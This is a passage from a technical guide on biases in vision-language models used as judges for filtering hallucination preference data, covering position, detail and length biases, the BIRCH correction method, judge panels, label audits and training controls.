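The same tests also show a simpler problem that a builder can easily check for, which is that a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the texts. Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts in each creative-writing pair and recorded how often a judge picked the same position both times, meaning it preferred a different text each time. A judge choosing at random would do this half the time. GPT-4o-mini did it 78.7% of the time and Kimi K2.6 only 10.6%. Scoring every pair in both orders and dropping those where the verdict changes removes these cases, but takes twice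 as many judge calls.

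## Why judges prefer the more detailed answer, and what reduces it

Running each comparison in both orders shows whether a judge favours a position, but not whether it favours detail, because the detail moves with the answer. Favouring detail is the more dangerous bias in a hallucination filter, because it can reward invented details. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, call it informativeness bias, where informativeness means how much an answer offers beyond the bare minimum, such as background or examples.

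In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the photograph doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the second answer, although the same model replied that the name wasn't visible when asked the question directly.

### How much the image changes the verdict

Zou and colleagues tested judges on two sets of answer pairs with human preferences. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs about photographs, charts, maths problems and other images. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 harder pairs, many of them about hallucination. The team corrected the human labels they found to be wrong, then ran each judge with and without the image. The difference is the image reliance score:

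$$\text{image reliance}=\text{accuracy with the image}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

| Judge | With image (MLLM-as-a-Judge) | Without image | Image reliance | Image reliance on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28% | 62.46% | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 59.96% | −1.01 | 2.52 |

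Removing the image lowers GPT-4o's score by one percentage point on the first set and about three on the second. LLaVA-1.6 scores slightly higher on the first set without the image.

### When the more detailed answer is wrong

To find out what the judges were relying on, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers, without the image, and pick the more informative answer. On 100 pairs from each set, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, people had preferred the more detailed answer in 68% of pairs and the less detailed one in the other 32%. The informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between these two groups:

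$$\text{bias}=a-b$$

where a is the accuracy when the more detailed answer is better and b is the accuracy when it is worse. An unbiased judge would score about zero, however accurate it was.

GPT-4o's bias is 59.0 points. Together with its overall accuracy, this is enough to work out a and b:

$$0.68a+0.32b=66.45,\qquad a-b=59.0$$

Substituting b = a − 59.0 gives a = 66.45 + 0.32 × 59.0 = 85.3 and b = 26.3, the same figures that Zou and colleagues report. When the less detailed answer is the right one, GPT-4o picks it 26.3% of the time, much less often than a coin toss would.

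These figures also imply that GPT-4o picks the more detailed answer about 82% of the time. A rule that always picked it would be right 68% of the time without using the image. None of the eight judges in the study beat 68% with the usual prompt, though Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.6%. If the two groups were the same size, GPT-4o's accuracy would be the average of 85.3% and 26.3%, or 55.8%. Zou and colleagues found about 55% when they balanced the groups by dropping pairs.

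Their conclusion that judges are "nearly blind" to images goes too far, because they also found that the bias was larger without the image, by as much as 18.6 points. Suppose GPT-4o's bias rose by 10 points, to 69, without the image. The same equations would then give accuracies of 18.5% where detail misleads and 87.5% elsewhere. Adding the image would raise the first by 7.8 points and lower the second by 2.2, for a net gain of one point. The image can therefore have a larger effect on the pairs that matter most to a filter than a small image reliance score suggests.

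The prompt may also explain some of the bias. Its criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail along with accuracy, so a judge that rewarded detail was partly following instructions. A prompt limited to accuracy might produce less bias, but Zou and colleagues don't report results for one. They found the bias in models from several developers: 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52.9 for Llama-3.2-90B and 29.5 for the small Phi-4-multimodal.

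For preference data, the direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. If GPT-4o labelled 10,000 pairs with the same mix, about 3,360 labels would be wrong, and 2,360 of those would favour a more detailed answer that people had rejected. Random errors largely cancel out in training, but these would not, because they all favour the more detailed answer. Among the pairs in which the less detailed answer is better, only 26.3% of the labels are right, so the reward gap at which right and wrong labels balance is log(0.263/0.737), or about −1.03. Because the gap is negative, a model able to recognise such pairs would learn to prefer the answer with the false detail. A filter with this bias would thus teach the model to hallucinate, and the model's answers would look richer to anyone who didn't check them against the images.

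The harm from preferring detailed answers depends on how often the extra detail is false. The pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge mostly come from different models and cover many tasks, whereas a dataset builder usually compares several samples from one model. If that model tends to add false details once it has run out of true ones, the less detailed answer could be better in well over 32% of pairs.

### Detail and length

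More detailed answers are usually longer, so the preference for detail might actually be a preference for length. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy when the longer answer is better minus accuracy when the shorter one is. It was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both far below the models' informativeness biases.

They then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, Llama-3.2-90B's from 52.9 to 40.2 and LLaVA-1.6-34B's from 60.2 to 36.7. So length explains perhaps a quarter to two fifths of the bias in these models. The true share could be higher, because a judge might reject the padded answer for its repetition,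 and the experiment would count that as a preference for detail.

Some judges also prefer longer answers when the task involves only text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. A score of +1 means that a judge always preferred the longer version, and −1 that it always preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, both compatible with no preference in a sample this small. GPT-4o seems to strongly prefer specific detail but to have no preference for filler.

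The direction of length bias also varies by model and task. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this bias with 1,610 pairs of answers to questions that require reasoning about images. In some pairs, a short chain of reasoning is correct and a long one is wrong, and in others the reverse is true. A third group pairs a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with long but wrong reasoning.

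| Judge | Short reasoning correct, long wrong | Long reasoning correct, short wrong | Bare answer correct, long reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 47.4% | 72.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 3.5% |

GPT-4.1 favours long reasoning and Qwen3-VL-4B favours short. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that GPT-4.1 tended to score longer critiques higher. GPT-4o slightly favours short reasoning here, the opposite of its bias in Zou and colleagues' test. A correction tuned on one judge or one kind of question could therefore increase the bias in another.

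The very poor results in the last column exaggerate the bias. Chen and colleagues used questions for which none of their models had produced correct reasoning, so the judges probably couldn't solve many of them either. A judge that reaches the same wrong answer as the long reasoning will choose that reasoning whatever its length. The bare answer is also hard to assess because it gives no reasons.

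Training can reduce length bias. Chen and colleagues generated short and long reasoning, both correct and incorrect, and paired them so that length didn't predict which was right. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the 1,610 test pairs was 24.7% before training and 26.2% after fine-tuning on 142,000 existing preference pairs. Adding 13,000 of the new pairs raised it to 34.2%, and a version that used them in reinforcement learning reached 44.5%. This is still below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because the bare-answer pairs make up more than half the test.

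### Knowing the answer and still choosing wrongly

Zou and colleagues argue that when a judge favours a false detail, it can often see that the detail is false. They give cases in which the judge answers the question correctly itself but still picks the wrong answer. One prompt asks for a meticulous description of a picture of a cat on a laptop. The first answer is plain and correct. The second mentions the cat's attentive ears but calls the black laptop silver. Phi-4-multimodal preferred the second answer for its detail, even though the model's own description of the picture said the laptop was black.

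In another case, GPT-4o had to judge answers about what was written at the top of the left page of an open book. Asked directly, it read the title correctly. As a judge, it said that the title was on the right page, as the longer answer claimed, and chose that answer. The longer answer seems to have changed GPT-4o's account of the image, which goes beyond putting detail ahead of accuracy.

These are selected cases, and Zou and colleagues don't count how often this happens. One of their experiments suggests that it explains only part of the problem. They had each judge answer the question first and then compare the two candidates with its own answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs in which detail misleads rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. If it could answer most of those questions correctly, the gain would probably have been larger, unless its choices didn't follow its own answers either.

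Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They kept the image, question and answer fixed, and changed only whether an explanation came with the answer. Fourteen judges had to accept or reject each of 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning |
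|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

On questions prone to hallucination, a plain explanation cut the rejection rate for wrong answers from 50.9% to 30.0%. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques were, on average, no better at lowering it than plain explanations. Generic text that had the form of an explanation but didn't support the answer slightly increased rejections, so the extra words alone did not cause the drop.

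The explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, but did not clearly change how well they distinguished correct answers from false ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more correct answers. A filter with a fixed pass mark would still let more false answers through. The effect should be smaller when a judge compares two answers that contain similar amounts of explanation. But an answer often supports an invented detail with another detail, as when it says that a customer is paying and then mentions the banknote in her hand.

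Not every newer model is affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. GPT-5.6 Luna also improved, from 28.1% to 38.5%, but was more easily misled on a separate set of questions. Persuasive explanations also caused errors on easy questions that the judges could answer correctly by themselves. This systematic test supports Zou and colleagues' cases.

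### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues' own remedy is BIRCH, a way of judging that needs no extra training.

1. The judge receives the image, the question and both answers. It corrects each answer against the image, removing claims the image doesn't support and noting why.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor, which keeps the true details from both.
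3. In a second call, it compares the original answers with the anchor, still with access to the image, and picks the better one.

For the two descriptions of the market stall, a good anchor would include the handwritten sign and leave out the banknote and the bicycles. The judge could then confirm the sign, which only the second answer mentions, and find that the other two details are missing from the anchor. A reference written without reading the answers might omit the sign, and the judge might then treat the sign as false.

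| GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge | All pairs | More detailed answer better | Less detailed answer better | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Its own answer as a reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as a reference, it became less biased but also rejected true details, so its overall accuracy fell. BIRCH improved both groups. Llama-3.2-90B gained the most, with its bias falling by 17.0 points and its accuracy rising by 9.8. Weaker models gained less, probably because they correct the answers less reliably. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, gained 3.3 points of accuracy. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 5.8 points.

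Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o picks the more detailed answer in more than half of the pairs where that answer is the wrong one. In the earlier example, about 1,750 of the 2,360 labels that wrongly favoured the more detailed answer would remain.

BIRCH adds one call per pair, which increased LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's time on one GPU from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds per pair. The increase could be larger for long descriptions, because the extra call writes two corrected answers and a merged one, while an ordinary verdict takes a sentence or two.

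The method fails if the anchor is wrong. In one example, the question was how many likes a TikTok user had, and the correct answer was 5,200 million. The longer answer gave 5.2 million, GPT-4o copied that into the anchor, and the comparison then confirmed the mistake. The prompt for the second call describes the anchor as reliable and accurate, so the judge has little reason to question it. GPT-5 gave anchors written by Gemini 2.5 Flash an average correctness score of 4.38, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the original answers, so most anchors are probably an improvement, although GPT-5 can miss errors too.

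A correct anchor doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. When the question was what was inside a balloon, one answer was that it held a light gas, while the other described the balloon at length without answering. The anchor gave the contents as gas, probably helium, but GPT-4o still chose the longer answer. A dataset builder could ignore the final verdict and instead count the false claims that the judge removed from each answer. Zou and colleagues didn't test that, but it would use the corrections directly and leave less room for a general preference for detail.

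### Scoring answers without the right image

Many filters score one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on this task with 1,804 samples and nine kinds of bias. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after a change to the question or image. Five of the changes remove or replace something essential, so the score should fall. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, the measure for these changes is the average of

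$$\frac{\max(0,\;y-\hat y)}{y-1}$$

A drop from 9 to 3 gives 0.75, and a drop to the minimum score gives 1. The other four changes shouldn't matter, such as flipping the image or adding a caption of it to the question. For these, the measure is the average of

$$1-\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}$$

which is 1 if the score stays the same. Higher is better on both measures.

| Judge | Image replaced with a black one | Image replaced with an unrelated one | Question and image both removed |
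|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.373 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 |

If GPT-5.1 had originally given every answer a 10, its 0.192 would mean the average score was still about 8.3 after a black square replaced the image. The judges were much better at noticing an unrelated question (0.976 on average), which they can detect from the text alone. They were also fairly stable under the harmless changes, with averages between 0.835 and 0.905.

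Some of these high scores are defensible. One question is whether a large logistics building is more likely to have brick or metal walls, and a judge can reasonably guess metal without a picture. Others are not, such as when Lee and colleagues replaced a financial document with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated but still assessed the calculation, whose numbers could only have come from the document.

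The judges could not decline to score an answer in the main test, so Lee and colleagues repeated it with three of them and gave them that option. GPT-5 mini declined to score only 8.8% of the answers paired with a black image and 4.0% of those paired with an unrelated image.

The large gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 makes this a useful test for choosing a scorer. A builder can score a few hundred answers with the right images, then score them again with the images shuffled. A scorer whose ratings barely change is mostly assessing the text. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because noticing that a picture of a market stall has been swapped for one of elephants is much easier than noticing that a banknote is missing.

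### Which remedies help

Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias, which was small in Soumik's five text judges, at 0.04 or less on the same scale from −1 to +1. Soumik counted a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. On LLMBar, a set of text pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, this lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels from 73.4% to 62.3%, largely because ties replaced correct verdicts. This matters less for preference data, because a builder would drop a tied pair rather than mislabel it. But if a judge prefers the answer with the invented banknote in both orders, the mislabeled pair stays in the data.

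Telling the judge to ignore length is easy but seems to do little. The prompt for BIRCH's final comparison includes that instruction, and GPT-4o still had a length bias of 20.3 points and an informativeness bias of 44.8. Cai and colleagues found that warning judges about misleading explanations, or having them solve the question first, protected them only partly and inconsistently. Matching the lengths of the answers in a pair removes the length cue but leaves most of the preference for detail.

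More specific instructions work somewhat better. Lee and colleagues had judges break the task into criteria, inspect the question, image and answer separately, then combine the findings. GPT-5 mini's score on black images rose from 0.111 to 0.372. Its average over all nine tests rose only from 0.612 to 0.645, because it became less stable under harmless changes and worse at noticing unrelated questions. A simpler instruction to check every input helped GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B but made LLaVA-Critic-7B worse. In Soumik's tests, reasoning step by step before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged.

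The preference for formatting is easier to fix. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%. Stripping the formatting from every answer before scoring removes this cue and takes almost no effort.

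A separate accuracy score is worth asking for only if the builder uses it to choose the label. Soumik had judges rate accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, then give a verdict that didn't have to follow from those ratings, so they could still let completeness outweigh accuracy. Agreement with people on ordinary text conversations changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and Llama's agreement on LLMBar fell by 8 points.

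Judges also have trouble separating criteria, as GPT-4V seemed to with helpfulness and faithfulness. For *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments on one criterion at a time, and treated freedom from hallucination and visual detail as separate criteria. In 68.9% of the 299 open-ended prompts, one answer was better on some criteria and worse on others. The model judges also assessed one criterion at a time, but the best one matched the human judgments on every criterion for only 32.8% of the prompts. With an average of 3.3 criteria per prompt, that is about 72% accuracy per criterion if the errors are independent. Xiong and colleagues had removed the pairs on which three strong judges agreed, so ordinary pairs should be easier to judge.

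Using several judges from different families reduces the leniency that models show towards their own mistakes, but not a bias they share. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on a second dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower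 correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies.

Voting can strengthen informativeness bias. In Zou and colleagues' data, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.2-90B are right on 26.3%, 39.3% and 29.3% of the pairs in which detail misleads. If their errors within each group of pairs were independent, a majority vote would be right on only 23.5% of these pairs, less often than any of the three models. On the other pairs, the vote would be right 92% of the time. Overall accuracy would rise to about 70%, so the panel would look like an improvement even though its bias, the gap between the two accuracies, would grow to 68 points.

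A panel of judges seems more useful for finding errors than for choosing the better answer. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) used a committee of vision-language models in a competition on marking false passages. Marking a passage when at least two judges flagged it ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese on the correlation measures, and second in English. Requiring three votes lowered the average overlap with the human markings from 0.49 to 0.46. These rankings don't show how much the committee improved on its best member. The drop with three votes does suggest that judges often miss errors that others catch, and a vote on which answer is better wouldn't record those errors.

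## Testing whether the filtering worked

A builder can test a filter in three steps. First, people check a sample of the labels, which can expose a bad filter before any training. The builder then trains models on the filtered pairs and on control datasets. Finally, the builder compares the trained models using a judge or measure that was not used in the filtering.

### Auditing the labels

A simple random sample consists mainly of the most common kinds of pair, so it is better to group the pairs by score margin and by which answer is longer, then draw the same number from each group. Wide-margin pairs with a longer chosen answer are especially important to check, because a scorer that rewards detail can give the worse answer a much higher score. The builder can estimate accuracy for the whole dataset by weighting each group's result by its share of the pairs. The sample should also include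 discarded pairs, since a filter that discards good and bad pairs at the same rate doesn't improve the data.

To detect a preference for detail, the builder has to group the results by which answer people preferred, not by which one the scorer chose. Grouped this way, Zou and colleagues' figures show that GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when people preferred the more detailed answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less detailed one. Grouping the same results by GPT-4o's choices hides this bias. The figures imply that people agreed with 71% of its choices of the more detailed answer and 46% of its choices of the less detailed one, so an auditor could easily conclude that it chose less detailed answers too often.

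*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example of how to do the marking. More than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, ranked the answers, and wrote down their reasons. Experts checked the work periodically and sent poor annotations back. When all the answers to a question were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one.

To audit a hallucination filter, annotators can review the image or video and the two answers in random order, without seeing the scorer's label or reference. They mark every false claim and important omission, then say which answer is more truthful or call a tie. They also say whether the better answer is good enough to imitate, because a scorer can rank two answers correctly even when both are bad.

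The number of pairs depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If people agree with a share â of n labels, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, with z = 1.96) is

$$\frac{\hat a+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The last column of the table converts the interval into the share of pairs left after wrong labels cancel right ones, 2a − 1.

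| Pairs checked | Agreement | 95% interval | Share left after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 67.0% to 88.8% | 34% to 78% |
| 200 | 80% | 73.9% to 85.0% | 48% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 55% to 65% |

Two hundred pairs are enough to tell a usable filter from a poor one. Splitting them into four groups leaves only 50 in each, so getting a reliable figure for each group takes closer to 1,000. If each filter is tested on a separate sample, a test needs about 900 pairs per filter to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85%. Running both filters on the same pairs and having people check only the pairs the filters label differently takes much less work.

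In *MM-RLHF*, annotating a question with long answers took more than 8 minutes on average. At 8 minutes per pair, marking 200 pairs would take about 27 hours, and 1,000 would take about 133. Two people should mark part of the sample independently, because how often they agree limits any scorer's measured accuracy. In Li and colleagues' check of GPT-4V, people agreed with each other only 76% of the time.

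### Training on control datasets

A model can improve after training on filtered pairs for reasons unrelated to the filter. Each control below tests one of those reasons, with the starting model and training settings held fixed.

| Control dataset | How to build it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Keep every pair with its original label | Whether filtering added anything |
| Random pairs | Draw as many pairs at random as the filter kept | Whether the choice of pairs mattered, or only their number |
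| Random labels | Keep the filtered pairs but flip a coin for each label | Whether the scores mattered at all |
| Length-matched | Keep pairs whose answers make similar numbers of claims | Whether the labels mainly taught the model to write more or less |
| Different scorer | Have a model from another family score the same answers | Whether the gain depends on one scorer's habits |
| No images | Train on the same pairs with the images removed | Whether the model learned anything from comparing text with images |

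Alqahtani and colleagues ran the unfiltered control in 2026, and it produced most of the improvement. When Compagnoni and colleagues kept tied pairs, about nine tenths of the labels were arbitrary, which made the run close to a random-label control, and that model improved too. These results make it hard to attribute a gain to filtering when the gain is measured only against the untrained model.

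The effect of dataset size can also be mistaken for the effect of data quality. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on three published datasets and then on 5,000 random pairs from each. They tested the models on MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues' set of 96 questions about images, where a judge scores each answer from 0 to 6. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 2.95 before this training.

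| Training data | Full dataset | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| POVID (17,000 pairs, with errors inserted by GPT-4V) | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| RLHF-V (5,700 pairs, with human corrections) | 3.15 | 3.25 |
| VLFeedback (80,000 prompts, ranked by GPT-4V) | 2.96 | 2.92 |

POVID ranks first when each dataset is used in full, but when the datasets are the same size, it does no better than VLFeedback and much worse than RLHF-V. Each method's reported result is the best from a search over training settings, so small differences in the table mean little. Anyone building such a dataset should fix the training settings in advance and repeat each run with several random seeds.

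The same study trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on its own answers, ranked by either the same 7B model or its 34B version. On a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge is given the images, the model scored 2.75 before training, 2.72 after training with the 7B scorer, and 2.94 after training with the 34B scorer. The 34B scorer had also agreed more often with the labels in existing preference datasets, for instance 91% of the time against 79% on VLFeedback. These results are consistent with better labels making better models, but they come from a single pair of scorers.

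Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a fuller comparison in *LLaVA-Critic*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision to judge answers, mostly by imitating GPT-4o's scores and explanations. They then used it to label training pairs, and compared it with a reward model built on human preferences and with the original LLaVA-OneVision, which had not been trained as a judge. In each case the 7B model wrote five answers per prompt and went through three rounds of DPO.

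| Source of the labels | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| Untrained scorer | 3.79 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 |
| Human-preference reward model | 4.01 | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 |
| Trained critic | 3.91 | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 |

The untrained scorer produced between 82% and 95% of the trained critic's gain on these tests. The comparison doesn't include a run with random labels, which would have shown how much of that gain came from the labels and how much from the training procedure. The human-preference model scored highest on MMHal-Bench, the only one of the four tests devoted to hallucination, but its lead of 0.10 over the critic is too small to trust on 96 questions. If scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.3.

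The critic also had an advantage on three of these tests. Its training data included verdicts that GPT-4o gave using the evaluation prompts of MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-in-the-Wild and WildVision, though not on those benchmarks' questions, so it may have learned which answers their judges score highly. On LiveBench, whose prompt was not in the training data, the critic led the untrained scorer by half a point.

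In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3B vision-language model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs with and without their images. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench. The model seems to have learned which answers sound better, which doesn't require the images. The labels may still have been correct, since correct labels can also follow patterns in the text. But a builder who sees the same result has no evidence that training on the filtered data taught the model to check its statements against the image.

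In the LLaVA-Hound project, Zhang and colleagues included a control without a scorer. They always marked the existing correct answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. Training on these pairs lowered average accuracy on three of their long-answer test sets from 66.1% to 62.8%, whereas training on the scored pairs raised it to 75.5%. But the control also changed the source of the chosen answers, and it must have marked many good answers as rejected, so random labels on the original pairs would have been a fairer test.

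None of the comparisons described here used a length-matched training set. This is a serious gap, because such a comparison would reveal both biases covered earlier, towards detail and towards saying little.

### When the scorer also marks the exam

DPO teaches a model to write what the scorer prefers, even where the scorer is wrong. If the same scorer then evaluates the model, the mistakes the model learned from it count as improvements. LLaVA-Hound and video-SALMONN 2 both have this problem, but each also includes some independent evidence.

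LLaVA-Hound's score rose from 62.65% to 70.75% on public video questions that were not written for the project. ChatGPT marked the answers, but it only had to compare them with known correct ones, which model judges do fairly reliably. The gain remained when Zhang and colleagues changed the version of ChatGPT.

| ChatGPT version used as judge | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 74.83% | 82.03% | 7.20 |
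| June 2023 | 62.65% | 70.75% | 8.10 |
| November 2023 | 67.76% | 77.61% | 9.85 |

This is decent evidence that the model got better at answering questions, but with single-word correct answers it says little about invented details.

The new long-answer test was meant to fill that gap, but it is much less independent. Its questions come from GPT-4V captions, like the training questions. Its judge is the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which also scored the training pairs. A score of 3 counts as correct, the same cut-off that separated chosen answers from rejected ones.

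The published averages suggest that the model learned to clear that cut-off. On the long-answer questions about MSVD videos, accuracy rose from 66.99% to 73.64%, while the average score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5,

$$\text{average score}=1+P(\ge 2)+P(\ge 3)+P(\ge 4)+P(5)$$

where each P is the share of answers with at least that score. The share scoring 3 or more rose by 0.067, which should have raised the average by as much if nothing else had changed. It rose by about 0.03, so the other shares must have fallen in total. Either fewer answers earned a 4 or 5, or more earned a 1. The questions about TGIF clips show the same pattern, with accuracy up by 7.9 points and the average up by 0.05. On the other test sets the average rose by at least as much as the cut-off alone would explain, so the effect isn't universal.

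The abstract of *video-SALMONN 2* reports a 28% reduction in captioning errors. That is the drop in percentage points, from 50.7% to 22.9%, and the relative reduction is 55%. GPT-3.5 applied this measure both to choose the training pairs and to score the test. The test has its own videos, human-written captions and hand-checked event lists, so the model couldn't benefit from errors in the training references. It could still benefit from any consistent error in GPT-3.5's scoring, such as overlooking a certain kind of false event.

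The comparison also credits preference training with the effect of adding audio. The starting model couldn't process sound, and about 6 of the 34 events in an average test video involve audio. The fall from 33.7% after the first round to 22.9% after the sixth is a fairer measure of preference training, because the model could process audio at both points.

The independent evidence in *video-SALMONN 2* is stronger for completeness than for truth. People who watched the videos preferred the trained model's captions, and its Elo rating was 170 points above the starting model's, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. But they judged completeness and correctness together. On the detailed-caption part of VDC, a separate benchmark, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 46.1%. When GPT-4o answered questions about videos from captions alone, it got 65.9% right with the trained model's captions and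 64.3% with captions it had written itself. An invented detail would lower that score only if a question involved it. To confirm that the hallucination rate fell from 27.4% to 12.9%, people would need to mark false claims in captions from before and after training.

### How the judge changes the verdict

The original MMHal-Bench judge is a text-only model. It receives a list of objects in the image, the question, a human reference answer and the tested model's answer. A score below 3 means the tested model's answer contains a hallucination. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes penalised correct answers for being more detailed than the references. In a manual review of results for two models, they disagreed with its score on 21 of the 96 questions. They made MMHalBench-V, which keeps the questions and instructions but uses GPT-4o as the judge and shows it the image.

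| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Text-only judge | Image-seeing judge | COCO objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.95 | 2.75 | 68.1% |
| DPO on POVID | 3.16 | 3.07 | 73.5% |
| DPO on the model's own answers | 2.88 | 2.94 | 68.5% |
| A mixture of both | 2.83 | 3.10 | 74.5% |

The mixture made the model worse when the judge saw only text, but gave the best of the four results when the judge could see the image. A possible explanation is that this model mentions more of the objects actually present, as the last column shows, and the text-only judge may have had no record of many of them. But the judge model also changed, so the image may not account for the whole difference.

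The text-only judge's scores also vary too much to be trusted to two decimal places. Another table in the same study gives the untrained model 3.06 instead of 2.95, and that difference of 0.11 is as large as the supposed harm from the mixture. The published scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B are 1.94 in *LLaVA-Critic*, 2.19 in *MDPO* and 2.22 in Lim and colleagues' paper. A builder should therefore score the starting model and the trained one in the same session with the same judge, and never take the baseline from another paper.

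*ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) still uses text-only judging. It gives GPT-4.1-mini the original instructions and assigns a score of 0 whenever the judge's reply has no valid rating. The benchmark's rule then counts a formatting failure by the judge as a hallucination by the model, though such failures are easy to count separately.

Benchmarks with fixed answers also have faults. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 answers marked wrong and found that the official answer was incorrect or debatable in about 20.

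Two hallucination benchmarks can give conflicting results. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO, the share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, which would look like success on its own, but the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination rose from 57% to 65%. *DA-DPO* (2026) lists the same results, along with a fall from 1510.7 to 1368.5 on MME, a test of general visual ability.

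### Precision and coverage at the same length

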